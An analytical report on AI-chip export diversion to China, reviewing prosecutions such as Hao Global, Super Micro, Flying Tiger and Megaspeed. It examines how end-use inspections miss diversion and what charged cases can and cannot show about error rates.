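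The newest US case, which is much larger, also involves payments. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling over $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) identifies him as Greg Lui of EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he routed servers through Malaysia and Singapore, using documents that named false end users.

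EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, according to the indictment. Such large payments are strange because shipping companies would ordinarily be paid to carry servers. The companies might have been collecting payments for genuine local buyers, but investigators could test this by asking who the buyers were and where the servers are now. The case is two months old, and Lui has not been tried.

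### Janford Realtor: a property company with no property business

US prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor LLC, of Tampa, Florida, as a front for buying Nvidia GPUs and sending them to China. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction. In November 2025, agents arrested Ho, Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, the head of an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied some of the chips.

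*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes four shipments from the indictment. Two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The chips traveled through Malaysia and Thailand.

The public accounts don't explain what first drew attention to Janford. Anyone reading the export filings would have had good reason to ask why a company with a realtor's name was shipping AI chips. Ho seems to have seen this problem too, since he tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to documents cited in FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

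A strange name doesn't show where chips went, since a property investor might buy servers for a data center it was building. Prosecutors rely on evidence that such an investor wouldn't leave behind, including allegedly fake contracts and false paperwork about the destination. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* also reports that the defendants received more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China. FOX 13 News says the defendants "made" nearly $4 million, but their profit must have been smaller if the transfers paid for the chips.

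*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the government is seeking to keep the 50 H200s permanently. Holding the chips proves that they existed and what model they were, but not what the defendants intended to do with them or that the earlier 400 reached China. No verdict on the four defendants appears to have been published.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

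The Texas case is the best documented, because a defendant admitted his part and agents watched some of the work in person. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The U.S. Department of Justice made the pleas public that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025).

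#### Two orders from Lenovo

Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China's account of his plea agreement. He began with 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the US, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped.

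The second buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards. He named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. When he tried to export the first batch through Atlanta in February, BIS agents detained it. The published accounts don't make clear why the agents chose that shipment.

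The court documents give no indication that Lenovo took part in the smuggling, though selling thousands of controlled chips to a company with almost no assets looks bad. Lenovo says that Hsu lied to it about his identity and paperwork. Neither point settles whether Lenovo should have noticed.

#### The adapters bound for Canada

After Atlanta, the ring used warehouses around New York. In March 2025, a shipping company there began filing export declarations for "adapter" products going to an air freight building near Toronto's airport. It declared that the goods needed no license and left out their export control classification number. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, describes leaving that field blank as a way to conceal a shipment's contents. But exporters of ordinary uncontrolled goods can often leave it blank too.

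The agents looked up these declarations in May, after a source had led them to the chips. They found that the declared seller was a Colorado company whose address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Before that visit, the record would have shown an American firm sending computer parts to Canada, which would have given even a specialist looking for H100s little reason to open the boxes.

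On May 10, a representative of the company that ran one of the warehouses told agents about 14 pallets of Nvidia GPUs in New Jersey, with 26 more on the way. An undercover agent visited two days later and saw two workers covering Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand agents couldn't find anywhere. One worker said the change was for "export purposes".

The worker later told investigators that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, had hired him for four or five such jobs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint against Gong, members of a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses" posted photographs of baseboards. One photograph showed a measuring tape beside an Nvidia label, and another member explained that the new stickers had to cover both the trademark and the barcode.

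#### A million dollars for the chips

BIS took the goods, and the people expecting them concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered the agent $1 million to return the goods if inspectors could see them first. Six inspectors arrived with an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards and photographs of Nvidia products under SANDKYAN labels. Whoever prepared the inventory therefore knew what was in the boxes, whereas an owner deceived by a supplier might have believed they contained adapters.

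The $1 million arrived, and three trucks came for the cargo the next morning. This time, BIS agents detained the cargo openly. Fox values it at about $30.3 million and says agents found no export license or license application for any of the goods.

Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organized the inspectors. In the messages Fox quotes, another participant asked that the inspectors not mention China, and Yuan replied "Alright". Fox also alleges that Yuan discussed giving BIS a false story about the customer. Some messages are more ambiguous. After the detention, Yuan asked what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods and wrote that the reply should be "based on the facts".

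Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026. No verdict seems to have followed. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, but no sentence appears to have been published. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, and judges often postpone sentencing a cooperating defendant until related trials are over.

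The pleas confirm that diversion took place, but not that $160 million of chips reached China. That figure includes both completed and attempted exports. Fox puts Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more, and agents stopped part of the second order in Atlanta. A total of confirmed smuggling based on press releases would probably include some chips that agents intercepted.

### The Thai orders that never shipped

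Prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers for Chinese customers and ship them to China through Thailand, naming Thai companies as the end users. All their known orders failed, so there was no completed shipment to examine.

In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, of which 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China, according to Gerut's 2026 article. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an order for 232 servers, worth about $61.8 million, that was under discussion by January 2024. The server maker, probably Super Micro, noticed that emails about the purchase included a company based in China but not the Thai buyer. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, also had doubts. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the deposit.

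This would have been one more canceled sale that nobody investigated if someone hadn't sent BIS an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of the negotiations. English tried again in April, asking for 500 H100s for a different Thai company, with a certificate naming it as the end user. Gerut reports this second order as 500 servers, which would be a much larger deal.

The strongest evidence came almost two years later, in February 2026, when officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on his return from Rome and took his phone and laptop. The phone contained a group chat called "GPU Partnership", which prosecutors say the three men used to plan purchases for China. When Kelly drafted a pitch that referred to Chinese customers, Zheng allegedly told him to delete the reference because it would attract the US government's attention.

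English's messages contain evidence both for and against him. He wrote that he wanted a written assurance that "nothing illegally is going on", since he could lose his relationship with the supplier. But when Kelly described a company with a convincing website and financial records, English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. Zheng wrote that nobody could use their talk as evidence. A court may still have to decide how much of that talk was serious.

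Authorities arrested Zheng on March 22, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. CRN reported that a grand jury had indicted them, but Gerut wrote in May that the government still had until June to decide on formal charges, so the March document was probably a complaint. It is unclear what happened after June.

Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its screening works. The sellers did stop these orders because of the kind of mismatch BIS tells them to look for. The case can't show how many similar orders got through, or how many honest Thai buyers had orders refused because an intermediary was based in China.

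### Singapore: 917 servers and an unknown destination

By July 2026, Singapore's police had charged four people and four companies in the fraud case that began with an anonymous tip. According to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026), the four people include the former chief executive, finance chief and head of sales of the Aperia Group, which sold servers and computing services. Several of them also face money laundering charges.

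A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court in November 2026 on 41 charges. Police allege that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). This brings the total charged to five people and six companies.

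CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the charges as consenting to money laundering by two companies in which Shi was a key officer. The police theory therefore seems to be that Aperia got the servers by fraud, so they were criminal proceeds when it passed them on. Proving that would not show where the servers went.

The number of AI chips involved is also unclear. If all 917 machines were eight-GPU servers, they would have held 7,336 chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports only that the servers "may contain" Nvidia processors, though its headline calls them smuggled. No published inspection has settled either question.

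The police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Large sums may support the fraud and money laundering charges, but they are little help in locating the servers. Trade data can't show where the servers are either, because a sale between two Singapore companies creates no export record while the server stays in the country, and a later shipment to Malaysia appears in the records as lawful and very common trade.

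### The cases side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. All the amounts are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Quantity | Main evidence beyond shipping records | Status | Could the shipment record alone have shown diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of GPUs | Payments from China and Hong Kong, phone messages | Two people charged, no published outcome | No, the declared route was ordinary |
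| EarthMade | Over $300 million of servers | $176 million from shipping companies, allegedly false end users | Owner indicted | No, the declared route was ordinary |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported, two more shipments stopped | Allegedly fake contracts, payments from China, seized chips | Four people indicted, no published verdict | No, but the exporter's name was odd |
| Hao Global and Gatekeeper | $160 million exported or attempted | Relabeling seen by an agent, seized chips, messages, guilty pleas | One person and one company convicted, two people awaiting trial at last report | No, some exports were declared as adapters |
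| Thai orders | 232 servers in one order, none delivered | Emails from a tipster, phone messages | Three people charged, later status unclear | No, nothing was shipped |
| Singapore | 917 servers in the latest charges | Purchase and financial records, most of them unpublished | Five people and six companies charged | No, sales within Singapore leave no export record |

An accurate record of a shipment's last leg, such as H100s going from Singapore to Hong Kong, would have been strong evidence, but smugglers had good reason to make sure none existed.

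### Why the charged cases can't give an error rate

All six suspicions in the table led to charges, but this is weak evidence that suspicions about AI chips are usually right, because the table includes only cases that prosecutors thought they could prove. If investigators had looked into 1,000 suspicious purchases, the same six cases might have reached court whether 500 of those purchases involved diversion or only 20. The number of prosecutions gives a minimum for the number of serious suspicions, but it is almost no help in estimating how many others were false.

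The same applies to the features the cases share. Many involve companies with no obvious need for AI chips, intermediaries in Southeast Asia and money from China. These features show an investigator what diversion can look like. To judge how reliable they are, the investigator would also need to know how many honest companies have them, and indictments don't include that information.

Charged cases are a skewed sample of smuggling. Agents could enter a New Jersey warehouse and search a phone at Newark because both were in the US. If the buyer, the warehouse and the phones are all in Malaysia, American prosecutors depend on the local police. The US cases therefore probably overrepresent schemes with an American middleman. They may also overrepresent careless people, because smugglers who don't discuss China in group chats are harder to convict.

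Insiders and informants matter a great deal in these cases, perhaps because tips are better than shipping data at finding diversion, or because prosecutors prefer cases with a witness. A suspicion based only on customs records might be just as correct but never go to trial. People outside the government can't tell which explanation is right without the files on the cases that prosecutors declined.

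Suspicion also takes time to turn into charges. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer quoted in Gerut's 2026 article, says most export investigations take years to develop. More than two years passed between the first Thai order and the arrests. Many purchases that looked suspicious in 2025 and 2026 could still lead to charges, so the absence of a case is not yet a sign of innocence.

Other prosecutions have the same limits. In the Super Micro case, a broker has pleaded guilty while the company's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over server exports in August 2026, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). More cases will reveal more about how smugglers work, but not how many suspected buyers were innocent.

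### Suspicions that fell apart

No authority appears to have announced that it closed an AI chip inquiry without charges because the buyer proved innocent. The nearest example comes from the Megaspeed inquiry, which remains open, where Singapore police decided they lacked the evidence to charge one person. Some buyers must have been cleared without any announcement. An agency that finds the servers in the right data hall has no duty to announce it, and the company has little reason to tell its customers that it was under suspicion. Acquittals and dropped charges would be public, but no AI chip case seems to have ended in either yet.

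An older case, not involving chips, shows that a technology prosecution can fail even when the messages are genuine. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xi Xiaoxing, chair of the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia, and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. They alleged that he had shared the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films, with colleagues in China in breach of an agreement with its owner. The emails were real, but experts who examined the drawings, including one of the device's inventors, concluded that the drawings did not show the pocket heater. Prosecutors dropped the charges that September.

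Xi's case concerned scientific information, and no goods went missing. Investigators are less likely to misidentify an AI chip they have in hand, since it has a model name and a serial number. They can more easily make mistakes when they must infer from a chat what an absent chip was or where its buyer meant to use it. In the Thai case, where no chips were delivered, the prosecution depends heavily on such inferences.

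## Buyers who passed inspection and were later linked to diversion charges

A *false clearance* is an end-use check that passes a buyer or shipment involved in diversion. It is counted in the statistics as an innocent result, and usually stays there unless somebody finds other evidence. In two criminal cases from 2026, one in New York and one in Taiwan, buyers of AI servers allegedly got around such checks.

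### The Southeast Asian buyer of Super Micro servers

In *United States v. Liaw*, prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. They allege that the three men directed a Southeast Asian company, unnamed in the indictment, to order servers that were really for customers in China. The dates below come from *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) and *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026).

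| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The scheme allegedly begins |
| 2024 to 2025 | The company buys about $2.5 billion of servers |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers allegedly go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits the company's stock |
| December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer inspects it |
| March 19, 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the indictment, and agents arrest Liaw and Sun |
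| October 8, 2026 | Sun pleads guilty to four counts |

The company's purchases totaled $2.5 billion. Prosecutors have quantified the diversion only for a few weeks in spring 2025, at $510 million, or about a fifth of the purchases. Much of the rest may also have gone to China, but prosecutors haven't published a total.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants tried to convince both the company's auditors and the Commerce Department officer that servers already sent to China were still in the buyer's warehouses.

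It is unclear whether the December visit was a false clearance. Prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the inspection, but they don't say whether it worked or how BIS rated the check. The officer may have believed what they saw, or BIS may have sent the officer because it already suspected the buyer. The grand jury indicted the three men about three months after the visit. That is very fast for an export case, so investigators were probably working on the case before December.

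Even a perfect inspection that month would have come seven months after the $510 million of servers left, too late to keep them out of China, though it could have stopped later sales.

The declared location, a warehouse, was itself a reason for doubt. AI servers in storage earn nothing and lose value as newer hardware comes out. An honest buyer whose data center isn't ready should be able to say where the building is and when it will have power, and an auditor can ask about that without opening any boxes.

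#### The company's position and the state of the case

Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the company is not a defendant. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave, dropped Sun as a contractor, and said the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to The Washington Times (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the men had deceived the company as well. The independent directors opened an investigation, and in August the company said it had dismissed several employees after an internal inquiry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

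Super Micro also said that month that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That statement doesn't cover Liaw, who left the board after his arrest.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, though no other report seems to confirm the date. Chang had not appeared in court by October. Sun pleaded guilty and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Sun's plea makes this a case of confirmed diversion, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw is guilty.

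### The Taiwanese order for 130 servers

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people, according to Lee and Blanchard's *Nine indicted over AI server exports*. Eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the export of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and the ninth is charged in a related case about money taken from a distributor. The eight include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's.

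Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the controls that the defendants allegedly got around. A buyer of B300 servers must be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, must document who will use the servers and for what, and may not resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both Nvidia and Super Micro must also visit the site.

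Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, got onto the approved list and ordered 130 servers. It declared that it would install them in Taiwan, in space rented from the data center company Chief Telecom. At 10 kilowatts or more each, they would have needed at least 1.3 megawatts.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the site didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. Flying Tiger had never leased enough space for them either, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly hid these problems from some of the employees who went on the site visit. The Nvidia manager then reported that the verification was complete and asked the company to approve the order. Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers.

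The servers came in three deliveries of 2, 64 and 64. Prosecutors say that 74 of them reached Chinese customers. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong.

Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were bound for Japan. They had noticed irregularities and asked for the permit that Taiwan requires for strategic high-tech goods, according to 葉 (2026), *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*. The investigation as a whole grew out of a drug case, if SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* is right. Neither account describes the site visit as the source of suspicion.

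The sellers of the 74 servers made more than $21.2 million, or about $287,000 per server, according to prosecutors. That is plausible as profit, since The Next Web reports that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, nearly double the American price. With margins like these, a smuggler can put a lot of work into getting through an inspection and still make money.

Two defendants, including the head of the distributor that handled the order, confessed during the investigation, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four others, including the Nvidia manager. The man they say ran Flying Tiger was still wanted in August.

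Nvidia is not accused of wrongdoing and says it will help the Taiwanese authorities. Super Micro says its cooperation with those authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

Nvidia has also cut more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list, according to The Next Web. Some of those customers are probably honest companies that can no longer buy the chips because of what Flying Tiger allegedly did. Nobody has published how many of them Nvidia had a specific reason to distrust.

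### A deceived visit and an ignored warning need different safeguards

If a buyer deceives an inspector, the inspector's report is honest but wrong, and a second inspector who looks at the same things will probably make the same mistake. Evidence that the buyer doesn't control helps, such as the electricity company's record of the building's power use. The seller could also check the chips' identity and location over the internet, if the chips are built to allow it. Unannounced visits would also make deception harder, where the host government and the landlord permit them.

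Better inspections won't help if somebody ignores a warning, as when an employee knows that the site can't run the servers but the sale goes ahead anyway. To prevent this, inspectors should send their measurements directly to compliance staff who earn nothing from the sale, and only those staff should be able to release the order, with a written reason.

In Taiwan, the employees who knew nothing about the site's problems were allegedly deceived, while the Nvidia manager allegedly knew about them and didn't pass the warning on to his superiors. They could have asked for the site's power contract and compared it with the 1.3 megawatts or more that the servers needed. The rules also put sales staff on the inspection team, which didn't help. 葉 reports that Super Micro employees are suspected of having earned bonuses from the order.

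The Super Micro case in New York has the same mixture of warning signs and alleged deception. The compliance team imposed holds, which two of the defendants allegedly worked to remove, and the people who made the later visits were allegedly deceived.

BIS can miss a warning without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, specialists opened no investigative lead for seven unfavorable Russia and Belarus checks. Opening a lead automatically for every unfavorable rating would prevent such omissions.

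Sellers could also time return visits to the delivery schedule. By the time Super Micro released the third batch to Flying Tiger, the buyer should have had 66 servers running in Taiwan. A return visit then would have had a good chance of catching the diversion, because 66 working servers are much harder to fake than an empty room with enough power. The visit would delay an honest buyer by a few days, or longer if its building wasn't ready.

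Sometimes a buyer diverts the servers a month after the inspector's visit. The favorable rating was correct on the day, so it isn't strictly a false clearance, but the buyer still appears as innocent in the statistics. Only repeat visits or continuous monitoring can detect this kind of diversion.

### If 5 percent of the favorable ratings were wrong

BIS rated 544 of its 676 Russia and Belarus checks favorable. If 5 percent of those ratings were wrong, BIS would have missed about 27 violations in addition to the 38 it recorded. The minimum violation rate would rise from 5.6 to 9.6 percent, and officers would have caught only 38 of about 65 violations (58 percent) at the places they visited, excluding the 94 checks they couldn't complete.

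| Share of favorable ratings that are wrong | Missed violations | Total with the 38 recorded | Share of all 676 checks | Range for innocent parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 38 | 5.6% | 80.5–94.4% |
| 1% | 5 | 43 | 6.4% | 79.7–93.6% |
| 5% | 27 | 65 | 9.6% | 76.5–90.4% |
| 10% | 54 | 92 | 13.6% | 72.5–86.4% |

The ranges in the last column again depend on how many of the 94 unverified parties were innocent.

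A small error rate among the favorable ratings has a large effect because there are so many of them. If 7 percent were wrong, the number of violations would double. By comparison, a 5 percent error rate among the 38 unfavorable ratings would clear only about two companies.

The 5 percent is invented, and the two criminal cases don't provide enough information to estimate the real rate. The Taiwanese visit was a company inspection, the result of the BIS visit in the New York case is unknown, and nobody has counted how many similar visits reached the right conclusion. The rate for AI chips could be higher than for the goods in the Russia and Belarus checks, since a buyer who expects to make hundreds of thousands of dollars per server has more reason to prepare for an inspector.

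BIS could roughly estimate the share of buyers that passed inspection but diverted goods by sending different officers back to a random sample of them. If the officers revisited 60 buyers and found that 3 had diverted goods, the estimate would be 5 percent, but with so few visits the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 14 percent. The officers would also have to work out whether the goods had disappeared before or after the first visit.

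Counting buyers can also understate how much was diverted. Suppose BIS clears 100 buyers. Ninety-nine are honest and bought $25 million of servers each, and the other bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent them all to China. Only 1 percent of the favorable ratings would be wrong, but about half of the servers by value would have been diverted.

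## The Megaspeed investigation: a suspicion unresolved after two years

Prosecutors in the New York and Taiwanese cases believe they know what the inspectors missed, but it is still unclear whether Megaspeed International diverted any chips. US officials have suspected the Singapore company since 2024, and Singapore's police have investigated it since early 2025. Both have questioned its former chief executive, and Nvidia has sent teams to look for its chips. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged Megaspeed, and no authority has cleared it. The company denies wrongdoing.

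Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include Alibaba. It split off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, in 2023 and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Megaspeed raises several of the red flags that BIS lists for AI chips. It is new, it has bought an enormous number of chips since October 2022, and The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that only two employees were in its Singapore office on a weekday. As with other young cloud companies, none of this is strong evidence of diversion, and the people who run servers in Malaysia wouldn't work from the Singapore office anyway.

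### Two governments start separately

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after it found "suspicious activity" while monitoring chip shipments, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Neither department appears to have said what the activity was.

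Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry in February 2025. They suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations about server purchases. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says no other country had asked for the inquiry.

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. On June 24, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, present. Singaporean authorities learned of the American interest in the company only that day, about four months into their own inquiry. Police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore and could otherwise have left.

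BIS does not appear to have published its rating of the check. Singaporean officers took part, so it probably happened at the Singapore office. The Americans could have read contracts and questioned staff there, but they couldn't have counted servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

### How both inquiries slowed down

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case and told them that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, cites The New York Times for this account. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its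 work.

In the joint statement's plainer account, Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June check. Both accounts could be true. Justice prosecutes export crimes, so the transfer isn't suspicious in itself. But a pause does more damage in this case than in most, because the chips may be moved or sold in the meantime.

Singapore's police wanted information about Super Micro, which had supplied servers, to find out whether servers had left Malaysia. The ministry says the company gave limited cooperation. Singaporean officials asked the US authorities for help on July 7, 2025, and have repeated the request several times since September. Both governments were investigating the same company, but the requests have had little result. The Americans may have had a legitimate reason to hold back, since they were preparing their own criminal cases.

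In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to establish that Huang had committed any offence over the possible inaccurate declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They issued her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

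### More chips in the trade records than in the data centers

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg reported these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator. More than half of the GPUs, or at least 68,000, were Blackwell chips, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of these when they visited Megaspeed's data centers.

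Some of the rest were in storage. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed's orders were still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a data center site in Malaysia. In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, Nvidia said it had inspected more warehouses and had now located substantially all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found in them.

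*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further Bloomberg reporting that weakens Nvidia's assurances. Nvidia had told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but its count was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's teams worked from the same list, they could have found every chip on it and still missed 50,000 others. The discrepancy is a gap in Nvidia's records and doesn't show that 50,000 chips went to China.

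Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. The discrepancy could be innocent if Megaspeed rented the space through another company, so that the operator knew the tenant by a different name, or moved the servers out after the visit. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Sales records are probably incomplete when so many sales are indirect. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's products. It bought most of them from the US branch of a Chinese company that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying China's military.

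Nvidia was also checking its own sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later admitted to a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. An outside auditor's count would be more convincing, though Nvidia's inventory checks could still be right.

#### Deliveries after the sales ban

Nvidia says it has banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, although Commerce has allowed it to send parts and replacements. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, in November 2025. They cost about $787 million, or about $45,000 each, which is too much for them to have been spare parts.

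In the same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. This is hard to reconcile with a ban that had supposedly been in force for five months. Perhaps a server maker was still filling an order from before June, or the ban didn't apply to Nvidia's partners. The late delivery to Malaysia shows that a "no sell" list can fail to stop deliveries even when the seller has good reason to enforce it, but it is not evidence of diversion.

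### Three explanations for the gap

Megaspeed may have bought chips faster than it could install them, bought them to rent to Chinese customers without moving the chips, or sent some of them to China. Testing each explanation would require different records.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow installation | Boxed chips near unfinished data centers, and a stock that shrinks as the halls get power | Warehouse logs and the landlords' monthly power readings |
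| Lawful rental to Chinese customers | Chips running in Malaysia or Indonesia for companies such as Alibaba | Rental contracts, network logs, and proof of who owns Megaspeed and the chips |
| Physical diversion | Chips missing from a complete count, and some of them in use in China | The serial number of every chip sold, matched against the chips themselves |

#### Slow installation

The boxes at Sedenak and the warehouses fit slow installation well, and so does the timing. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived by about June 2025, after months in which the AI Diffusion Rule gave honest buyers a reason to import early.

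Megaspeed would have needed at least 170 megawatts to run 136,000 chips, at 10 kilowatts or more per server. Bridge Data Centers has since ended its contract with Megaspeed in Malaysia and reallocated 68.4 megawatts to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. That much power could run at most about 55,000 chips. Bridge was probably Megaspeed's largest landlord, so the company would have needed at least two more sites of nearly the same size to run everything it had imported. If those sites were late, tens of thousands of chips would have stayed in boxes.

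The cost of waiting counts against this explanation. If 60,000 chips, at the average import value of $34,000 each, sat idle for six months of a five-year useful life, the delay would waste about $200 million. A company might accept that loss if it could get no chips otherwise. It is harder to see why it would take another 17,544 in November, unless it had ordered them long before or had a separate site ready for them.

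#### Rental to Chinese customers

Alibaba's business explains why a company with Chinese roots would buy so many chips and keep them in Malaysia. *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) describes company records seen by Reuters that list $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia hardware, including $3.64 billion from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, in one month. The total is almost three times the imports in the customs records. Some of the deals may never have led to a delivery. The customs figures also stop in November 2025 and cover only two countries. But if Megaspeed received most of this hardware, Nvidia's 2025 visits covered only a fraction of it.

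Megaspeed couldn't rent out chips that were still in their boxes, so rental alone can't explain the gap. The explanation also requires slow installation, meaning that Megaspeed bought the chips for Alibaba to use and was waiting for the power to run them.

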